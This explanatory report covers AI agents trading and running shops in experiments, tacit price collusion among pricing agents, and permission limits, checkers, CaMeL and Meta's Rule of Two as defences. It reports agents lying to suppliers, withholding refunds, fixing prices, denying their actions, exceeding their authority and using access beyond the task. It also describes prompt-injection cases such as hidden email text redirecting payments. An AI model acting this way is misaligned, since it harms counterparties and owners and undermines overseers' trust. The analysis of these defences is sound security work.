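Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested how agents choose between sellers in a simulated market. Customers' agents looked for Mexican restaurants or contractors, and the businesses' agents sent them proposals. All the models favoured the first proposal they received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer. A business in such a market would gain more customers by replying faster than by improving what it sells. Whoever runs the marketplace also gains influence, because the order of search results strongly affects which businesses the agents choose.

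Some of the businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents with fake credentials or prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted, but GPT-4o and some smaller models sent all their payments to the businesses that used prompt injection. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, and newer models resist injections better, at least in their developers' tests. They may still favour the first offer, however, since a model can do that without anyone attacking it.

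When both sides use agents, the side with the better negotiator may gain at the other's expense. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents spent a week buying and selling belongings on behalf of employees in the company's San Francisco office. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, but employees exchanged goods based on only one. In two versions, it randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. People with Opus got better deals, but those with Haiku didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. A company that judged its purchasing agent by staff satisfaction could therefore overpay without noticing.

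### Shops run by agents

*Project Vend* (2025) describes the best-known real shop run by an agent, an experiment by Anthropic and the safety-testing company Andon Labs. In the first phase, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 sold goods from a fridge and some baskets in Anthropic's office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people did the physical work.

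The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that the agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also gave discounts to people who pressed it for them. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, the agent announced a plan to end discount codes but offered them again within days.

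For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, improved the agent's search tools and let it see what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of this improvement to a simple procedure that made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same model, so the chief executive shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses.

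The agent still had no payment interface in the second phase, so a person had to check its purchases. That seems wise given the other deals it tried to make. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. It also tried to hire a colleague as a security officer, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage.

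Andon Labs has since given agents more to do. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines in company offices, with sales of more than $14,000. Fortune (2026) describes a San Francisco shop whose agent, Luna, hired two full-time workers, and a café whose lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers by itself. Luna's workers are formally employed by Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay and has the legal duties of an employer.

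### Lies and cartels in Vending-Bench

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine business for a year of simulated time. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent. According to TechFeed, a model starts with $500, exchanges several thousand messages in a run, and is scored only on its final bank balance. The score is averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

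Claude Opus 4.6 did well in a simulation in early 2026, partly by lying. The unofficial site Claude World reports that it told a supplier it was a loyal customer buying more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you" and got a 40% price cut. It had actually bought from other suppliers too. It also promised a customer a refund and never paid it. In the Arena, it got its three rivals to agree to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Futurism adds that it sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later in simulated time.

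Conduct did not improve steadily in later models. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a claim by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman has an interest in the comparison, though he was citing Andon Labs. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found fewer cartels and no deception by the next Claude model, which also performed worse. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote and was the only model to start price-fixing in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations by Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

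In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed in the Arena, a simulated vending competition. They knew that their rivals were AI agents but not which models they were. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted on Reece's weblog (2026). This made it the cheapest seller and reduced its 65-cent margin by one cent. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Without competitors, Opus 5 averaged about $11,182, which Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) mistakenly gives as its Arena result.

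Andon Labs told the models to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance, and a model might reasonably treat a business simulation as a game in which bluffing is allowed. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would cheat real suppliers, although a business owner might give an agent instructions similar to Andon Labs'. The results are better evidence that models differ, since some cheated much less than others in the same simulation.

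### High prices without an agreement

The vending agents agreed on prices by email, which would be illegal for human managers in most countries. Fish and colleagues asked whether agents would also keep prices high if they could not communicate.

In one experiment, two agents ran competing firms. In each of 300 periods, each agent set a price, then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating or of the competitor being an AI. Each agent could write notes to itself for the next period.

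A formula determined how many customers each firm got. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

q₁ = 100 · e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1).

A lower price attracts only some of the other firm's customers because the products differ. The 1 at the end represents people who buy from neither firm. Each unit costs the firm €1 to supply, if we count in euros.

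Economists compare the result with two benchmarks. The competitive price, here €1.47, is the one at which neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing its price alone. The monopoly price, €1.92, is what a single owner of both firms would charge. A common measure of how far firms have moved from the first towards the second is the profit gain:

profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

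Profit gain measures where firms' profits fall on a scale from 0, the level under full competition, to 1, the level under monopoly. If firms would earn 100 under competition and 150 under monopoly, and they actually earn 130, the profit gain is 30/50, or 0.6.

With GPT-4, the agents consistently settled on prices above the competitive level, but their profits depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. A prompt that repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability produced profits close to the monopoly level. A second prompt, which mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, produced an average profit of 28.6 per firm. This is a profit gain of about 0.55, on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit (22.29) and 1 is the monopoly profit (33.75). Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the first prompt, and found an average profit of 27.19,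 a gain of 0.43. GPT-5.2 was thus less successful than GPT-4 at keeping prices high, even with the prompt that encouraged it more, but the result was still far from competitive.

### Why the agents don't undercut each other

The formula shows what an agent would gain by cutting its price. If both firms charge the monopoly price, each earns about €33.75 a period. If one cuts its price to €1.60 while the other keeps charging the monopoly price, the first earns about €40.70 and the other about €17. But if the other responds and both end up at the competitive price, each earns only €22.29. The first firm then gains about €7 once and earns over €11 less in every later period than it would have at the monopoly price. An agent that expects retaliation therefore has a reason to keep its price up, even if the firms have no agreement.

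The agents' notes sometimes included warnings about price wars. To test whether these affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with such a warning and had the agent set its price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by an average of about 4 cents, or 5% of the monopoly markup. Notes about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. These effects are far too small to explain the whole gap between the agents' prices and competitive prices.

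The agents also followed each other's prices, but only slightly. With the prompt that led to higher prices, a 10-cent cut by one firm was associated with a cut of about one cent by the other in the next period. That is much milder than the retaliation in the example above. The agents may have given the risk of a price war more weight than their rivals' behaviour justified, although an average over ordinary price changes is weak evidence of how they would respond to a drastic cut.

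### Would this happen in a real market?

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with the cheaper model DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% exceeded the monopoly price. With the second prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. Garra therefore reproduced the effect of the wording, but not the finding that both prompts lead to high prices.

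A more basic objection is that real markets have more sellers, and the sellers are less alike. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with DeepSeek-R1 that varied both the number of sellers and how alike they were. In the table, a "patient" agent is one prompted to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
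|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Prices were also close to competitive when an agent faced an older kind of pricing algorithm. The worry therefore applies mainly to markets with two to four sellers using similar systems. Such markets are common and include many airline routes. Differences between sellers are not a reliable safeguard, because when a larger model was paired with a smaller one, the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed.

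Bichler and colleagues tested a harsher market, in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Conventional learning algorithms usually push prices down almost to cost in such a market. Language-model agents kept prices high if they set a price every period and saw their rival's full price history. Agents that received only summaries and periodically chose a range of prices to draw from moved towards competitive pricing when they faced each other. A regulator who examined only the model and the prompt could miss this difference.

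All these experiments use simple, unchanging demand. They leave out new products, seasons and customers who remember being overcharged, any of which could make a rival's price cut harder to interpret. Keppo and colleagues say language-model pricing is too recent for good public data. The closest field evidence they cite is from Assad and colleagues, who found that older pricing algorithms raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them.

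Competition law generally punishes agreements, so two firms whose agents independently settle on high prices may have broken no rule. Even so, firms can't count on American prosecutors to accept ignorance as an excuse. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, as saying that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Garra tested three remedies in the simulation. A warning in the prompt reduced prices but left many above the competitive level. Charging agents the expected damages for high prices brought prices close to that level, and adding a competitor that set its prices at random pushed them below it.

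### Many firms, few models

Agents can also act alike without reacting to each other, because they run on the same model and read the same news. After the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic warned that failures could cascade if agents built on similar models tend to fail for similar reasons.

For example, suppose five banks each wrongly refuse credit to 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will refuse only one creditworthy applicant in 100,000. If they use the same model and the same data, all five will refuse one in ten. Each bank's error rate is the same in both cases, so none of them would see anything wrong in its own figures.

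In financial markets, a falling price could lead many similar agents to sell at once, which would push the price down further. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) found early signs of something like this in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024. Exchange-traded funds run by AI replaced their holdings about once a month, whereas a typical actively managed share fund took more than a year. Some of the AI funds traded even more during the market turmoil of March 2020, which the IMF saw as a possible sign of herd-like selling. Those funds used older machine learning, so this is only indirect evidence about language-model agents.

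A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of UK financial firms used AI, but only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. Firms were already relying on a few suppliers, with the three most common making up 44% of the outside model providers they named.

Claims about the effects of greater autonomy are projections. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee describes how a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk and lend too much or too little. It also considers trading systems that could learn to profit from crises and act to make them more likely. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies, listed correlated behaviour among AI's main risks to the financial system. In October 2025,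 it reported that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI use. None of these reports attributes a crash to AI agents.

### Losing influence one delegation at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues more broadly that economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people. Firms need workers and customers, who can go elsewhere, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do most of this work more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to respond to human preferences, even if nobody intends this and no AI system seeks power.

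Agents could gain economic influence entirely through voluntary steps. For example, a shop lets an agent set its prices because the agent reacts faster than the manager. Its suppliers start using agents to negotiate with it. A competitor that still employs people for these jobs has higher costs, so it either gives them to agents too or loses business. Each owner can cancel their agent's access at any time, but an owner who does so alone falls behind competitors. Meanwhile, wages become a smaller share of the economy, so workers have less to spend and less bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce each other, because companies that earn more from AI can also influence the rules that governments set for it.

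However, people who delegate work to an agent still own what it earns, just as people who let a fund manager invest their savings still own the savings. If agents do what their owners want, they should also be able to warn people that they are losing influence and help them agree on a response. Voters could tax the profits and share them out. On this view, gradual disempowerment happens only if agents do not really serve their owners or people fail to act on a problem they can foresee.

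This objection seems right about people who own a lot of capital. It is less convincing for people who live on wages, because they would depend on governments choosing to share the gains, and governments would need them less if Kulveit and colleagues are correct. Even good advice from an agent may not be enough, because the shop owner might know where the process leads and still be unable to afford to opt out alone.

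No experiment has tested the argument as a whole, since it concerns entire societies over years or decades. The agents in Project Vend needed a lot of human help to run a few fridges. Competitive pressure to delegate is easier to observe. In the PYMNTS study, most large US companies used agentic AI, but few would let agents complete tasks even with approval. If the argument is right, more of these companies should start to allow this, even where managers would prefer to make the decisions themselves.

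## Which limits on permissions reduce the harm, and what do they cost?

Competition may push companies to give agents more work, but each company decides how much an agent can do with its access. Suppose the invoice agent starts with far too much access: the clerk's whole mailbox, a database account that can edit orders and read the payroll, and a bank key that never expires. The clerk could misuse the agent, a stranger could redirect it, it could make a mistake, or it could take a step on its own initiative that the company would have refused. Some limits help against all four causes of harm and others against only one or two, but nearly all make the agent slower or less useful.

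### Less access, for less time

The 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, set out the rule of least privilege, which is that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. For the invoice agent, the IT department could remove access to the payroll, make the orders read-only and open only the mail folder where invoices arrive. These changes would help whatever the cause of the harm. The clerk could no longer learn her colleagues' pay through the agent, a stranger could not extract it by email, and the agent could not delete an order by mistake or to tidy up. But the agent would still need permission to make payments, which is the permission a fraudster most wants.

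Surapani and colleagues argue that deployers should apply the rule at several levels. Besides choosing an agent's tools, deployers can restrict the inputs each tool accepts, the data it returns and the permissions a sub-agent inherits. For example, a supplier lookup can return a bank account number without the contact person's home address.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software, because the agent chooses its own steps. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how to establish it when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. An agent handling a disputed invoice, for example, might need delivery records that the IT department hadn't thought to give it access to. Deployers probably tend to grant too much, because missing permissions cause complaints on the first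 day, while excess ones cause no trouble until there is an accident or an attack.

Agents sometimes use permissions they don't need. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, gave an agent running on GPT-5.1 file tools and a shell. In four of ten runs, it used the shell for a job that needed only the file tools. Removing the shell would not have hindered that job, but most coding agents need one. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide by a software engineer, warns that it is very hard to block particular actions once a program can run any command. For example, an agent barred from reading files outside its project could write a script that reads them.

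Short-lived credentials limit how long access lasts. When the clerk starts a payment run, the agent could receive a token valid for one hour and only for the invoices on her list, instead of a permanent bank key. The agent then could not pay anyone in response to an email that arrived overnight, and a token left in a file would soon become useless. This would help with redirection and with accidents like the one at PocketOS, where an agent found an old token in an unrelated file. It does little to prevent misuse by the clerk, who can start the run herself. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol supports part of this idea by letting an agent begin with narrow permissions and request more when an operation requires them.

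A token's time limit may not match the length of the task. The clerk may cancel the run after five minutes, leaving a token that works for another 55, or the token may expire halfway through a long list. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies, warns against checking permissions only once. In its invented example, a company approves a customer-support agent's access at start-up. An attacker later compromises a scheduling component, and the agent keeps using the old approval to reach customers' accounts, billing and refunds.

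### A check at every tool call

Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that a system should check every access, a principle they called complete mediation. In an agent, this means that a program between the model and its tools checks each call and can allow it, change it, refuse it or ask a person. The invoice agent's checker might have three rules: the payee's account must match the supplier records, the amount must match an order, and the total paid on any invoice must not exceed the invoice amount or bypass the manager's approval limit.

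The first rule stops a stranger from changing bank details, and the third stops both a duplicate payment and the €14,000 invoice that the agent split in two. None of the rules stops the clerk from paying her cousin if she can add suppliers and orders herself, so someone else should add them. The rules work even if an email has completely misled the model, because the checker does not rely on the model's judgment.

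Where a permission check runs affects the information available to it. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to email salary information to an outside address. A check at the email service can detect only that the token is valid and the recipient is outside, so it must either refuse all outside mail or send this message. A check in the host program can also detect that the agent had just read a stranger's invitation, but a sub-agent that calls the email service directly would bypass it. The review therefore recommends checks in both places.

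Somebody has to write the rules that limit an agent's use of tools. In *AgentGuardian*, Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) cite work in which strict rules on tool inputs reduced the success rate of attacks to nearly zero, but they note that the rules for an AI travel agent would have to list every possible destination. Their system instead learns the rules from a trial period of normal use, recording which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what inputs. It generalises from these records, for example to allow any email address at the company, and afterwards blocks sequences of calls it hasn't seen.

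This saves work but assumes that the agent behaved properly during the trial and that the trial was representative of its later work. If the agent split a few payments during the trial, the system could treat splitting as normal. An invoice agent observed only in March might be unable to process a credit note that first appears at the end of the year. Abaev and colleagues suggest excluding rare inputs or having IT staff review them, but excluding them makes the agent more likely to be blocked from legitimate tasks that seldom occur.

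Checks also take time. Surapani and colleagues estimate that a decision about task, origin and delegation may need tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds, a run with 200 calls takes 40 seconds longer, which hardly matters for invoices. Wrongly refused calls are likely to cost more. If a checker wrongly refuses a share f of legitimate calls, and each refusal is independent, a task with n calls runs without interruption with probability

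(1 − f)^n.

With f at 1% and n at 30, this is about 74%, so a person would have to step in on roughly one task in four. The review criticises studies of such defences for almost always omitting the rate of false refusals.

### Limiting the damage from one bad action

A network allow-list lets the agent connect only to named services, such as the mail server, the accounts database and the bank. This makes data theft harder and would keep an agent off GitHub, which one accessed in AISI's July test. It doesn't prevent a fraudulent payment, because the bank is on the list. An approved service can also pass data on, as the Teams service did in EchoLeak. *Agentic AI and Security* recommends running agents in containers, isolated environments in which the deployer controls access to files and the network, but notes that an agent can still leak any credentials stored inside. The main drawback of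 an allow-list is that the agent can't look things up on unlisted sites, such as a new supplier's website.

Caps on spending and volume help with all four causes, because they limit a loss whatever its cause. The company can lose at most the daily cap multiplied by the number of days until someone notices. A clerk trying to collect €380,000 through forty false invoices of €9,500 each would need at least 13 days under a cap of €30,000 a day. Her payments would also use up the cap and delay real ones, so suppliers would soon complain. But if the company normally pays €120,000 on the last Friday of the month, a cap of €30,000 blocks legitimate payments, and one of €120,000 offers little protection on other days. Separate caps for new suppliers may be a better compromise, because most ordinary payments go to existing suppliers.

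Delays give people time to undo an action. Railway, for example, waits 48 hours before deletion, and a company could hold the first payment to any new account for a day. Delays work especially well for errors, because the person who lost something usually notices and wants it back. The drawback is that some suppliers get their money late and deleted data stays on the disk. A delay also helps only if someone looks in time, and it can't recall information that has already left the company.

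Confirmation requires a person to approve the most consequential actions. Goel compares six kinds of limit and rates confirmation high on security, but lowest on autonomy and slowest. Because of approval fatigue, a company can use only a few such requests a day. Surapani and colleagues suggest showing the reviewer the exact operation, the data involved and the sources that influenced it, then letting the reviewer approve once, narrow the action, edit it or refuse. A finance manager might read, "€4,200 to a new account, number taken from an email received today." The checking program should supply those facts, because a mistaken or deceptive model could leave them out. Confirmation does not prevent misuse if the clerk confirms her own requests.

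Logs that name the clerk, the agent and the task discourage employees from misuse and help investigators tell misuse from a prompt injection, but they don't stop any action. The agent must not be able to change them. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent that updates company computers to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because it has permission to write to any file. Complete logs also create a privacy risk, because they gather supplier correspondence and personal data in one place that attackers would like to reach.

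Experimental evidence for these simpler limits is thin. Goel ran four scenarios ten times each without limits, and the agent went beyond its task in 40%, 90%, 100% and 100% of runs. He then repeated them with light defences, such as a list of permitted tools or the removal of secrets from the agent's environment, and concluded that they can substantially reduce unsafe behaviour. But he chose each defence to suit its scenario, so the results may not hold for deployers, who have to choose defences before they know what will go wrong.

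### CaMeL: deciding the steps before reading the mail

A checker with good rules can stop a bad payment, but a stranger's text may still have led the model to plan it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that keeps outsiders' text out of the planning entirely. It uses two models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out written instructions one line at a time.

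Suppose the clerk types "Pay the invoice Hartmann sent this week." The first model receives her request and the list of tools, but not the email. It writes a short program to find Hartmann's latest email, extract the invoice number and the amount, look up Hartmann's account in the supplier records, and pay. The second model has no tools. It only reads the email and fills in the invoice number and the amount.

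The interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its origin and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against rules the deployer has written. For example, a rule might allow an invoice to supply the amount but require the account number to come from the company's own records.

White text in Hartmann's email announcing a new bank account would not redirect the payment, even if neither model recognised the attack. The second model may well treat the announcement as genuine, but the program has no step that takes an account number from the email, and the second model cannot add one. If the first model had written such a step by mistake, the interpreter would have blocked the payment because the number was labelled as coming from outside.

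On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. (The paper's first version reported 67%.) An office that switched to CaMeL would lose about one in twelve of the tasks its agent could do before, if its work resembled the benchmark. Some of this loss is inherent in the design. An agent has to read the list before it can plan how to carry out a request such as "do everything on the list Anna emailed me", and CaMeL is designed to stop the contents of emails from determining the plan. Offices that delegate a lot of work this way would lose more.

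CaMeL also doesn't prevent several kinds of harm. A genuine supplier can overcharge if the rules let the email set the amount, and false text in an email can still produce a false summary for the clerk to act on. The system treats the clerk's request as trusted, so it offers no protection if she is the fraudster. The first model can write a wrong program by mistake, or one that splits a payment to get round a limit, and only the deployer's rules would catch it. When the rules can't settle a case, the user has to decide, which brings back approval fatigue.

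Later designs also enforce security around the model. Surapani and colleagues describe Fides, which tracks how confidential and how trustworthy each piece of data is as the agent works, and Progent, which applies written rules to the name and inputs of every tool call. Other researchers have proposed general patterns, such as reducing what an agent may do once it has read outside text. Abaev and colleagues object that most designs of this kind fix the permitted steps in advance and so adapt badly to surprises. The objection applies less strongly to CaMeL, which writes a new program for each request. In the literature that Surapani and colleagues reviewed, the best evidence for these defences came from tested prototypes, with no documented use in production.

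### Meta's Rule of Two

A company that can't rebuild its agents may want a simpler test, such as the *Agents Rule of Two*, which Meta proposed in October 2025. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example through human approval or another reliable check.

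The rule extends Willison's three conditions for data theft by adding the power to change things, so it also covers a fraudulent payment. The invoice agent has all three properties. To comply, the company could have a person approve every payment, or split the work between two sessions. The first would read the emails and list the amounts, and the second would pay from that list without seeing any emails. *Agentic AI and Security* recommends that programmers split their work in a similar way, with a person reading the file passed between sessions.

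That person matters because a file written by a model that has read a stranger's email may contain the stranger's instructions. If the second session's model reads free text from the first, the company has formally complied, but the injection can still reach the second model. Passing on only numbers in fixed fields would be safer, and CaMeL does roughly this.

Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled any pair of properties as safe. An agent that reads untrustworthy input and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

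A broader objection is that agents are most useful when they have all three properties, so the rule often leads to a request for human approval. The rule also addresses only redirection, as Meta acknowledges. It allows an agent to access sensitive systems and change them, as long as the agent doesn't process text from outsiders. Those two properties were enough for an agent to delete PocketOS's database, an accident in which no outsider's text played any part.

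### What current systems lack

Surapani and colleagues condense the literature into seven requirements for controlling an agent's authority. They rate three set-ups against these requirements: tools connected through MCP with OAuth tokens, Amazon's Bedrock Agents service, and a hypothetical arrangement in which one company's agent delegates work to another's.

| Requirement | MCP with OAuth | Bedrock Agents | Two companies |
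|---|---|---|---|
| Every action traceable to a responsible person | Partial | Substantial | None |
| Explicit statement of what the user delegated | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Authority narrows at each handover | None | None | None |
| Limits on the combined effect of permitted actions | None | None | None |
| Authority ends when the task does | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Independent check at every tool call | Substantial | Substantial | None |
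| Tamper-resistant records | Partial | Substantial | None |

These ratings are based on documentation, not on audits of working systems, and a system rated "substantial" can still have significant gaps. Bedrock traces every call to the agent's account but not to the person who assigned the task, so the clerk's name would still be missing from the record. In both real set-ups, tokens expire after a fixed time, whether or not the task is finished. The review attributes most of the gaps to components passing on a credential without a description of the task. A small company with one agent and a fixed set of tools can do without some of the requirements at first, and the review suggests that it start with identity, checks at the tool call and records.

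No set-up meets the requirement on combined effects. The review also rates ten families of security mechanism, and none covers that requirement more than partially.

The problem is fairly manageable for payments, because the checker can keep a running total for each invoice, supplier and day across all the company's agents.

Information is much harder to add up, as with the salary the clerk could work out from two averages. Database researchers have studied this problem for decades, but their methods assume a fixed set of data and statistical questions, whereas an agent combines emails, calendars and records in ordinary language. Systems that label data can track which sources went into an answer, but not what a reader could infer from it.

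A deployer can still block combinations it has thought of. For example, after an agent has read the customer table, the checker could refuse any email to an outside address for the rest of the session. That prevents a simple theft, but it also stops the agent from emailing a customer who asked about his own order. Surapani and colleagues suggest that before launch, deployers ask whether any two permitted tools could together disclose more than the task requires, and whether anything limits that combination. They think most deployers can't yet give a satisfactory answer.

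### Official guidance and how far companies follow it

The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on 1 May, with co-authors including the US National Security Agency and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests considering whether a repetitive process needs an agent or could be simplified or dropped.

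Taken literally, the advice would rule out an invoice agent that can pay €10,000 on its own. It is cautious but reasonable, because current products fail to meet many of the seven requirements. But it isn't binding on private companies, and a business that already relies on such an agent is unlikely to switch it off.

The US standards agency, NIST, is at an earlier stage. The paper by Booth and colleagues, published as a draft in February 2026, consists largely of questions, such as how to bind an agent's actions to a person's approval and how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has put together from several sources. NIST plans to produce a practical guide with examples built from commercial products. The project would start with agents inside a single organisation and leave outside agents from untrusted sources, where the gaps are widest, for later. According to *Advancing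 Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. Galluzzo was due to present the next steps on 10 November, so companies had no finished NIST standard to follow that autumn.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The first three risks are attackers hijacking an agent's goals, the misuse of tools, and the abuse of identity and privileges. The document also recommends "least agency", which means giving an agent no more autonomy than its task needs. It gives developers shared terms for these risks, but a risk's place on the list doesn't measure how often it causes harm.

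There is little good data on how many companies do any of this. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and Strata, which sells identity software. Only 28% of organisations said they could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. They infer that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack accountability. Even if it is representative, that inference goes too far, because it counts a company that can trace agents in nine of its ten environments as lacking accountability. Strata also benefits if companies believe they have a problem. The survey does suggest that complete tracing is uncommon, which fits the accidents at PocketOS and Amazon, where agents had access that nobody had meant to give them.

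Incentives may explain part of the delay. Surapani and colleagues point out that the operators of tools and services would have to build many of the checks, while much of the benefit would go to the companies whose agents use them. Inside a company, narrow permissions inconvenience developers, which gives them a reason to use shared keys or set up shadow agents.

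## Could authorised access lead to catastrophe without escape or weapons?

How strictly a company should limit an agent's access depends partly on how bad the harm could get. Agents have so far deleted databases, leaked files and run up bills using access that people gave them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses "catastrophic" for much larger harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

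### What people have counted

In May 2026, the data-security company Cyera published one of the larger counts, *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026). The researchers started with 7,246 public reports of AI incidents and kept 344 that mattered to businesses, 188 of which involved no outside attacker. A Claude model did much of the sorting, and the researchers reviewed the results. The count is hard to rely on. Its three categories add up to 218 cases rather than 188, and they include robotaxis, which are not agents in the sense used here. Three cases are $47,000 bills from agents stuck in loops, and the identical sums suggest that some may be retellings of one event. Cyera also sells products for this kind of problem.

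Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) at Texas A&M University checked their cases more thoroughly in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and had AI agents compare each with the most detailed source the agents could open, which led to corrections in 76 records. Two reports contradicted their own sources, including the one about the deleted Swedish television season, and seven remained unconfirmed. Of the incidents that met the researchers' criteria, 72 had done real harm, and 62 of those involved no attacker. The most common harm was lost data, in 32 cases. AI models also labelled the incidents, though one researcher read 30 chosen at random and agreed with all their labels.

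*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 events, including flaws that researchers demonstrated without harming anyone. A generative AI system acted in 336 of these events and did real harm in 81 of those, or 24%. Without the ten largest sources, that share rises to 40%, because some of those sources report mostly demonstrations. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, warn that their counts cannot show how often agents fail.

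The difficulty is that the number of published incidents has three components:

published incidents = tasks × harmful incidents per task × share of incidents that someone publishes.

The collections count published incidents, but they don't measure how much work agents did or what share of incidents was published. In Wang and colleagues' data, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, about seven times as many per month. If agents also did about seven times as much work per month, and people published the same share of incidents, agents were no more dangerous per task than before.

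Other counts use different units. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs an observatory for cases in which AI systems act against their users' intentions. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) seek evidence from real use because models may behave differently in tests. Eastern Eye (2026) reports more than 1,600 cases for 2026, but the observatory relies on people posting about them on X, and most of this year's posts came from software developers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that counts news events. One entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), covers a study of nearly 700 cases. Another, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), covers Anthropic's assessment of its own risks. *When AI Agents Act on Our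 Behalf* (2026) draws on two public databases for 695 incidents involving failures in how agents and people interact.

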